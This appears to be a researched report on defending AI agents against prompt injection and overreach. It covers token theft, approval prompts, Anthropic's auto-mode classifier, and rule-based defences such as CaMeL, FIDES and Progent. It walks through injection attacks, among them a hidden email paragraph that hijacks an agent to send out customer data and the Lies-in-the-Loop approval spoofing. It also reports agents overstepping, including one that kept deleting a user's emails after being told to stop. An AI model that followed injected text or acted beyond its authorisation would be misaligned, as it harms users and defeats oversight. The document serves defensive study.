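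Booth and colleagues mostly raise questions, such as how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also ask whether a user may see the combined result when an agent draws on several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any one of them. The first project covers agents that a company controls. It leaves out the large case of outside agents from untrusted sources, which they defer to later work, and the database company may see the shop's agent as one of these.

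The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk planned for November, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a post based on the comments, arguing that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence"; the paper used "AI" instead.) The centre has released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub where it will publish material and take feedback continuously. It has not yet published the practice guide promised in the paper, with worked examples built from commercial products.

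### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chat assistant made by the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce databases, and Drift stored the tokens for those connections.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers exported data from 8 August until at least 18 August, potentially affecting more than 700 organisations. According to Salesloft, the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. No customer had to click a link or approve anything, and Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

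The attackers searched the exported records for more credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. People paste these into support requests, which were stored in Salesforce. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

The attackers in the Drift breach stole tokens without hijacking a model, but an agent platform that stores tokens for many customers has the same weakness. If the tokens hadn't allowed access to support requests, the attackers couldn't have used them to get the passwords in those requests. Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would have helped little if the attackers also had the refresh tokens. The best evidence is for restricting network addresses. The attackers also tried a stolen token at the identity company Okta, but it failed because Okta accepted Drift's connection only from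 listed addresses.

### What revocation stops

Suppose the clerk discovers the hidden paragraph and withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox. The refresh token stops working at once, but the current access token may not, depending on how the mail service checks it. Some services look up each token in a central record on every request, so they reject a withdrawn token immediately. Others use signed tokens that contain their own expiry time and check the signature without looking anything up, so a withdrawn token can keep working until it expires.

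Other access and effects can outlast the grant:

| What the agent had or did | After the clerk withdraws the grant |
|---|---|
| Refresh token | Stops at once |
| Access token that the service looks up | Stops at once |
| Signed access token that the service doesn't look up | Works until it expires |
| Session cookie in a signed-in browser | Works until the session ends |
| Separate grant for the database | Works until someone withdraws it too |
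| Mail filter that the agent created | Keeps running until someone deletes it |
| Data that the agent sent out | Stays with whoever received it |

An MCP server between the agent and the mail provider adds another token. If the clerk only disconnects the agent from the server, the server may still hold its own token for the mail provider, which the clerk has to revoke with the provider.

The risk from mail filters is easy to miss. An agent with Gmail's scope for changing settings and filters could create a filter that deletes customers' complaints about missing parcels as they arrive. The filter belongs to the mailbox, so it would keep working without the agent's token.

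In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, twelve days after the first known export. This cut off both the attackers and every customer's working connection. Any keys and passwords in the copied support requests stayed valid until their owners replaced them.

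## Approving individual actions, by a person or a classifier

If the database company offers only a broad token, the clerk's agent can change any field of any customer's record. The shop can still prevent a bad change by checking each tool call before it runs. A person can do this through an approval prompt, or an action classifier can do it instead.

### How a prompt pauses a tool call

When the model outputs a call to the mail-sending tool, the scaffolding can hold the call and show it to the clerk for approval. If the clerk approves, the call runs. If the clerk refuses, the scaffolding returns the refusal to the model, which can propose something else. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the call's arguments before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The clerk could then correct a postcode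 without restarting the task.

The scaffolding has to enforce the pause for approval, because the model may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

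Products differ in when they ask the user for approval. Claude Code's manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode run actions inside a sandbox without asking, and ask when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Microsoft's Agent Framework can have the agent ask when its confidence is low, which won't help if a prompt injection leaves the model confident. Devin, a programming agent, shows the user a plan before it starts work and the changed code when it finishes.

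### When the approved action is not the one that runs

In many programming agents, the model writes the description in the approval prompt. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that an attacker who hijacks the agent then controls the description too. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated this in an attack it called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the user approves a harmless summary and a different command runs. An attacker can also add so much harmless text that the dangerous part scrolls out of view. The vendors that Checkmarx notified classed the attack as outside the threats they defend against.

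Weng sets four conditions for an approval that can be trusted. Software outside the agent must write the description of the action, and must base it on the real action. The description must include every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go. The agent must be unable to draw over the approval prompt or answer it. The approval must cover only the action shown.

To meet the last condition, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved action and compares it with the hash of the action about to run. If a hijacked agent gets approval for a message to one customer and then changes the recipient, the hashes differ and the software doesn't send the message.

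Describing an action accurately is harder. Weng's prototype analyses shell commands and marks any it can't interpret as uninspectable, which warns the user. In a test on 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs, it raised no warning for 10.0%, all of which used programs on its list of trusted tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the needless warnings but let more abuse pass without a warning. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass the sandbox or imitate the display, which are two of the hardest things to ensure.

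Calls to the clerk's tools are easier to review than shell commands. A call to change an address takes a customer number, a street and a postcode as arguments, and the scaffolding can show all three unchanged.

Even an exact copy of the call can mislead if the data behind it changes. The clerk might approve a message to a mailing list called "couriers", and someone might add an outside address to that list before the message goes out. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and reports a test with 1,377 tool calls proposed by language models. When the approval covered the call or its arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended with a broader effect than the user had approved. The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, does a trial run to find which people or records the call would affect and shows them to the user. It checks again just before execution and stops the call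 if the effect has grown. EffectGuard let no broadened effects through in the test, but it needs services that can report what a call would do without doing it.

A series of approved actions can also add up to something the user has forbidden. The clerk might allow the agent to look up customers, save notes to a shared folder and share that folder with a courier, without wanting the courier to have the whole customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore recommends that the prompt repeat the user's restriction word for word and state the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones. It should link each claim to the events behind it so that the user can check. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that an approval should cover timing and preconditions, such as a record being unpublished. A prompt built this way for the clerk might look like this:

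```
Your request:  update addresses of customers who have moved
Action:        send one e-mail
Recipient:     records@parcel-audit.example (never contacted before)
Contents:      names and addresses of 1,204 customers
Source:        customer database, read at 10:42 [show]
Effect:        the customer list leaves the company
```

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another way to show consequences to a reviewer, here a language model. The system runs the command first and records its effects, and the reviewer then decides whether to keep them. This can work for files on a computer the developer controls, but a mail service can't take back a message it has delivered.

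### How often people refuse

Even a good permission prompt only works if someone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Some of those rejections are surely requests for a different approach rather than responses to danger, but they still suggest that people read the plans.

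Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

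The published head-to-head counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943. Adding human review to the classifier would raise detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where their review could have made a difference.

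Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation explains the decline, but not why the testers' rate was already low at the start. Perhaps many testers didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs.

The artificial setting is the main reason for caution. A developer might be more careful with her own code, and the clerk with the shop's customers. Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product and benefits when people let it run for longer. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the cases Anthropic built the classifier to catch. Still, only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

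### What auto mode's classifier receives

The classifier in that study is part of auto mode, the Claude Code feature that replaces most approval prompts. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on those plans, so office workers like the clerk may soon rely on it.

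In the original design, the classifier doesn't review calls to read-only tools or edits to files in the project folder, which developers can inspect and undo through version control. It reviews most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, and would review the clerk's calls to the database.

For each action it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't argue that an action is safe. It also removes tool results, where an injection would be. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look hostile.

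If the hidden paragraph makes the clerk's agent e-mail the customer list to a stranger, the classifier can catch this without reading the paragraph. It can compare the clerk's request, which was about addresses, with a message that sends out 1,204 of them. It could miss a false new address for a real customer, as Chrome's critic could, because the classifier's input leaves out the e-mail that would show where the address came from. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of information and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injections.

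The classifier decides in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage, in which the model reasons before it decides. In Anthropic's first published tests, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the actions it should have blocked. Across both stages, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, one more or one fewer miss changes that rate by about two percentage points.

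In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The clerk's instruction to "deal with the support e-mails" would be just as vague about which actions are allowed.

Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, called hard denies, even if the user asks for them. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Despite the name, a model still judges whether an action belongs in this category. For a refusal that doesn't rely on a model, Anthropic's documentation recommends a fixed rule in the administrator's settings, which blocks the action before it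 reaches the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead. If the server that reviews an action fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes.

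Returning to manual approval leaves the final decision to the same kind of reviewer who did so badly in the study, but under better conditions. A clerk who has seen no prompts all morning and then gets one after three blocked actions has a good reason to read it, if the prompt mentions those blocked actions.

### Production sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or above includes harms such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

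This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they did. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often, the difference across all sessions would be smaller than it looks. The result agrees with the controlled study but would be weak evidence alone.

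Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

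Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the held-out attacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the others. Anthropic notes that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but gives no results. Apollo also sells its own monitoring product. The paper lists several questions that the pilot left open, including whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when the agent publishes it, and what counts as a user's authorization in a task that runs for days.

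A fully independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a much worse result. Its 128 tasks made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents made 36.8% of all their changes by editing project files, which the classifier didn't review. But it also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

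Ji and colleagues published in April, before the improvements that followed Apollo's test. They don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Their tasks resemble many office requests, though. "Tidy up the customer records" has a clear aim but leaves the agent to decide the limits. A clerk who writes "change only the delivery address, and only for customers who wrote in this week" gives the classifier definite limits to check each action against.

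### People who are not programmers

Coding tests may be a poor guide to how well a clerk would supervise an agent, since a clerk can't judge a shell command but knows what it means to send out a customer list. Yan studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases, messages and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action themselves, a second had a model review each one, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

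People who set rules in advance blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's counts also allow a rough estimate of the share of excessive actions the other two methods blocked. At four rules per person, the 140 rules came from 35 people, who blocked about 40% of the 245 excessive actions they faced. Adding the reported differences to that figure gives about 60% for people asked to approve each action and about 54% for the model, a gap too small to mean much in groups of this size.

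A rate of 60% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described consequences in plain language. They had also just practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so they had frequent reason to refuse. Hostile e-mails would be rare in the clerk's job. The clerk would probably start out more like Yan's participants and become more like Anthropic's testers as the weeks went by without an attack.

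Another possibility is to train a model to predict what each user would decide. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to teach an imaginary assistant which personal data it could share with various tools. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

People shared too much far more often than too little. When they thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they correctly judged the data unnecessary, they refused to share it only 62.5% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive items such as passports and children's names.

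The researchers then combined a language model that had examples of a person's earlier choices with a system that looked for people who had chosen similarly. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, about 16 percentage points more than a program that always predicted sharing, which would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's choices, the language model scored 66.9%, slightly below that program.

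The model also granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused. When it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it was confident on only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. Wu and colleagues present the work as a first exploration.

More fundamentally, the model learns to repeat people's decisions, including the bad ones. If the clerk habitually approves everything, an accurate model of the clerk will too. Auto mode instead compares an action with the user's request and a list of dangers, so it could reject a dangerous action that the user would have approved.

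### The objection to probabilistic checks

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he objects that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study (Willison, 2026). In March he had written that he distrusted AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature".

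The objection is strongest when someone is attacking the system, because attackers can choose their wording and try again. If a classifier misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 52% chance in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, but that doesn't necessarily help the defender, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it against every customer of the same product.

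Anthropic replies that people are probabilistic reviewers too, and that in its study they missed 86% of the dangerous commands. It also cites an injection test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) on an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

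Anthropic's reply is a sound argument against going back to constant approval prompts, but it doesn't address Willison's proposal to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, such as the clerk's tool for sending mail.

The two positions are compatible in practice. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments, and the current documentation warns that the feature doesn't guarantee safety. Tasks like the clerk's are harder because the agent needs the dangerous tool. The shop can't remove the tool for changing addresses, so it needs some check on how the agent uses it.

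*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research proposals and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tend to offer AI-based checks as the only alternative to constant permission prompts, and that users can't always control those checks.

### Decisions that still need a person

A person is worth interrupting when the decision is rare, the harm would be hard to undo, and the person knows or can find out something that the classifier can't. Few of the clerk's approvals would pass this test. In the shop, the work could be divided like this:

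| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the support mailbox | No check on each search | It is routine and changes nothing |
| Change one customer's address | The classifier at the time, then the clerk in a list at the end | Thirty separate prompts would teach the clerk to click |
| Change an address when the sender doesn't match the customer | The clerk, before the change | The clerk can telephone the customer |
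| Send customer data to a new recipient | A fixed refusal | The task never requires it |
| Connect another account or accept a wider scope | The clerk or an administrator | It is rare, and the access may last for months |
| Delete or change records in bulk | An administrator, after reading a plan | The damage could be large and hard to reverse |

Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

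The list at the end of the task is closer to a plan than to a permission prompt. It could show each customer's old and new address beside the sender of the e-mail, and the changes would not take effect until the clerk approves them. The clerk would also see the evidence that auto mode removes from the classifier's input. Nobody has tested whether a clerk would read such a list carefully every Friday for a year. Putting the mismatched senders at the top would help, and code can do that without a model.

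## Checking tool calls against fixed rules

Ordinary code can also decide whether a tool call runs, without involving a person or a model. It makes the same decision for the same call every time, and persuasive wording in an e-mail has no effect on it. But it can apply only the rules someone has written, and it needs reliable facts to apply them to.

### Access to a tool and authority for one call

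When a developer gives the clerk's agent a tool for changing addresses, the agent can propose any new address for any customer. Deciding whether it may change customer 4817's address to a particular street requires a separate check of the values in the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls choosing which tools an agent gets "capability gating" and checking each call's values "per-call authorization".

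In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, published an audit of three products for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general toolkits, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. According to the audit, all three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call against a policy by default. They do check types, so they would reject a number where an account name belongs, but they would accept an attacker's account name because it has the right type.

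To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system, and LangChain ran it. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe comes only from reading its public code, and Stripe's own servers may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim a security flaw in any of the products, because their makers leave this check to the developer.

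The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a piece of code between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The tool is on the operator's list.
- Each restricted argument, such as the payout account, has a value the operator has approved.
- Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- A call that needs protection against accidental repeats carries a key from a trusted source.

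ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error during the check. It refused the payout call that LangChain had run, 48 handmade variations on forbidden calls, and 29 forbidden calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

These tests are small, and one person wrote the rules, the gate and most of the attacks. Persuasion doesn't work on fixed rules, but they can still have ordinary bugs. For example, a prototype of ScopeGate checked only whether a payment was above the ceiling, so it let through the special value "not a number", which is never above anything.

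Mellafe Zuvic insists that the approved values must never come from a model's output, even when someone drafts the policy in advance. That works for a payout account, which the merchant already knows. But the clerk can't approve new addresses in advance, because they arrive in the e-mails, so the shop needs rules that compare a call with other facts.

### A policy for the clerk's task

The shop wants an address to change only for the customer who sent the e-mail, and mail to go only to recipients the clerk named. A policy for the agent's four tools might look like this:

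```
search_mail(folder, since)
    allow if folder is "support" and since is at most 7 days ago

look_up_customer(email)
    allow if email is the verified sender of a message found in this task

change_address(customer, new_address, message)
    allow if message was found in this task
    and its verified sender is the e-mail address on that customer's record

send_mail(to, body)
    allow if the clerk's request names every recipient in to

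any other call
    refuse
```

"Verified" means the mail service has authenticated the sender's address, which it can do only for domains that support authentication. The code gets the sender's address from the mail service and the customer's from the database, so the model can't supply either address.

Suppose customer 4817 has moved and message 31 contains her new address. The agent proposes `change_address(4817, "12 Mill Lane", 31)`. The code finds that the sender of message 31 matches the e-mail address on record 4817, so it allows the change.

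Message 32 contains the hidden paragraph. If it hijacks the agent, the agent tries to look up every customer, and the code blocks this because most of them haven't written this week. The agent then tries to send the details it has to `records@parcel-audit.example`. The code blocks that too, because the clerk named no recipients in the request. If the attacker wants the woman's parcels instead, the agent might cite message 32 as the reason for changing her address. The code blocks the change because she didn't send that message.

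However, the agent could cite message 31 and still enter the attacker's street. The code would confirm that message 31 came from customer 4817 and allow the change. The rule checks who sent the message but not whether the new address came from it. Searching the message for the exact street wouldn't be reliable, because customers write addresses in many ways and the agent tidies them up. A better solution is to track where each value comes from.

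### CaMeL plans before it reads

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM design, in which one model plans the work and another, without any tools, reads untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that two later systems, CaMeL and FIDES, use this design to keep untrusted data away from the planning model.

Edoardo Debenedetti and others published CaMeL in 2025. It separates a task's control flow, the choice of steps and their order, from its data flow, the values that pass between them. In the clerk's task it would work like this:

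1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the e-mails. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It searches the mailbox and stores the messages where the planning model can't see them.
3. When the program needs a fact from a message, the software gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, such as the new address.
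4. The software attaches labels to each value that record where it came from and who may receive it. A value made from several others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels on the arguments with a policy and either runs the call or refuses it.

The program might look like this:

```
for m in search_mail("support", last_7_days):
    answer = reader(m.text, "Has the sender moved? If so, where to?")
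    if answer.moved:
        customer = look_up_customer(m.sender)
        change_address(customer, answer.address)
```

The hidden paragraph reaches only the reading model. It may mislead that model about the attacker's own message, but it can't add a call to `send_mail`, because the program was finished before the model read the message. It also can't put the attacker's address on customer 4817's record. The program looks up the customer from the same message that supplied the address, so the attacker can change only his own record.

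That protection works only if the planning model wrote the program this way. If the program relied on the reading model's output to choose which customer to update, an attacker could name a different customer. The labels provide a second protection, since they would show that the customer number came from a stranger's message, and a policy could block its use.

The extra steps cost money. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about another defence, reports that CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many tokens. The design is also inflexible. If a customer writes that the new address is in an attached spreadsheet, and the program has no step for opening attachments, it cannot follow that helpful instruction, just as it could not follow a hostile one.

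### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the planning model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES makes this loop safer by hiding some results from the planning model.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether it is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part was, and its readers are the people allowed to read every part. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, the readers of a summary of both are:

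{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dave} = {Bob, Carol}

FIDES enforces two rules with these labels. A tool call with serious consequences may run only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The second rule would prevent the customer list from going to an outsider even if the hidden paragraph controlled the planning model's output.

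The trust rule would restrict an ordinary agent as soon as it read the first e-mail, because everything it did afterwards would depend on untrusted text. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

When the planning model needs information about the text to choose the next step, it can query a second model, which has no tools, and restrict the answer to a fixed form. In the clerk's task, it might send the question "Does message 31 report a move?" and accept only yes or no. A hostile message can cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain instructions. The second model then extracts the new address into another variable, which the agent passes to the tool for changing addresses.

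The strict version of the trust rule would still block this call, because a stranger wrote the new address. Costa and colleagues also describe looser rules for individual arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body. The shop could similarly require a trusted customer number but allow an untrusted street.

FIDES controls the data that the agent passes to a tool, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls could still infer something about secret data from those choices. Preventing that as well would mean banning most outgoing calls after the agent had read anything secret.

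*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and argument values, much like the shop's policy above, instead of tracking where data came from. Code refuses any call that the rules don't allow. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every request.

The model also proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's e-mail. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that e-mail. The list includes summarising the inbox and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that allow those steps. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts the recipient to that name.

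A hostile e-mail could persuade the model to propose a bad rule. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set allowed by the proposed policy, Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. The user must approve any other change, either directly or through a setting they have chosen. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

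In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised an earlier version of Progent because its automatic updates relied on a model to ignore malicious instructions. The May 2026 version includes the solver, which addresses this criticism. The paper also called writing the rules by hand error-prone, a problem that remains.

Progent's first policy would be hard to get right for the clerk's task. The request doesn't list the customers who have moved, so the model would have to allow changes to any record or to none. If it allowed changes to any record, a hijacked agent could change customer 4817's address without triggering the solver. If it allowed none, the clerk would have to approve each customer's change, much as with ordinary approval prompts.

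### Results on AgentDojo

All three systems were tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set built for this purpose. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own tools and data. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals, such as stealing a security code, gives 629 security cases.

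In each case, the attacker's instructions are in data that the agent has to read for the user's task. Code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

The table gives results with and without each defence. The FIDES figures for completed tasks are averages over the four environments. The CaMeL figures come from a later test by Ma and colleagues on two newer models, with each of the four environments weighted by its number of cases.

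| Test and model | Defence | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | None | 84% | 152 attacks |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | None |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES with policy checks | 50% | None |
| Progent, GPT-4o | None | Baseline | 39.9% |
| Progent, GPT-4o | Progent | About the same as the baseline | 1.0% |
| CaMeL rerun, Qwen3-235B | None | 65% | 21.5% |
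| CaMeL rerun, Qwen3-235B | CaMeL | 67% | 0.6% |
| CaMeL rerun, MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 72% | 3.1% |
| CaMeL rerun, MiniMax-M2.7 | CaMeL | 41% | 0.4% |

Figures are comparable only if they come from the same test and model. Costa and colleagues counted tasks completed without attacks, while Ma and colleagues counted tasks completed during attacks and used a larger version of AgentDojo with 949 cases.

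Every defence stopped nearly all the attacks, but FIDES completed far fewer of the user's tasks than an ordinary agent. Adding policy checks alone to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, and hiding text in variables recovered only part of the loss. Without the policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so its security depends on them. Many failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables, so a stronger model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same checks.

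How much CaMeL reduces task completion also seems to depend on the model. Ma and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. When they reran the test, they got 67% with one model and 41% with another, although the second model did better than the first without a defence. A planning model that writes poor programs will fail at harmless tasks too. Ma and colleagues built a competing system, and CaMeL's designers might have achieved higher completion rates with these models.

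Shi and colleagues got Progent's 1.0% in their main test, using a setting that approved every proposed expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the protection came from rules that a language model had written and revised. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The solver's guarantee depends on how carefully people review what they approve, and a clerk with thirty moves to process would struggle to review every request carefully.

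These percentages don't predict results in a real shop. The attacks in AgentDojo are mostly standard texts, and an attacker who adapts to a particular defence may do better against the parts that depend on a model. Adapting should help less against the guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL, because rewording an e-mail doesn't change its label.

### Wrong data that the rules allow

Even a policy without gaps can let harmful changes through. If an attacker breaks into customer 4817's mailbox, he can write from her address and ask the shop to send her parcels to his house. The sender is verified and the delivery address really came from the message, so the shop's rule, CaMeL and FIDES would all allow the change. The clerk could telephone the customer to check, but nothing in the code would flag the request.

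Reading models can also give false answers within the permitted form. Costa and colleagues describe an e-mail that makes the second model return an empty summary. The e-mail doesn't leak a secret or trigger a forbidden tool, but the user doesn't get the information. In the shop, a hostile message might stop the agent from detecting that its sender had moved, which would do little harm. But if the program gave the reading model several messages at once, one customer's message could corrupt the answers about the others, so the shop should process each message separately.

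Another weakness is that the database may change between the check and the write. Only a check at the moment the database saves the write can avoid this problem.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't be planned without reading the data. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. Based on their percentages, about 20 have steps that depend on what the agent finds, including nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Under FIDES's rules, reading the file makes the agent's later decisions untrusted, so it can no longer schedule a payment. Costa and colleagues regard this as the intended result, though it looks like a failure to the user.

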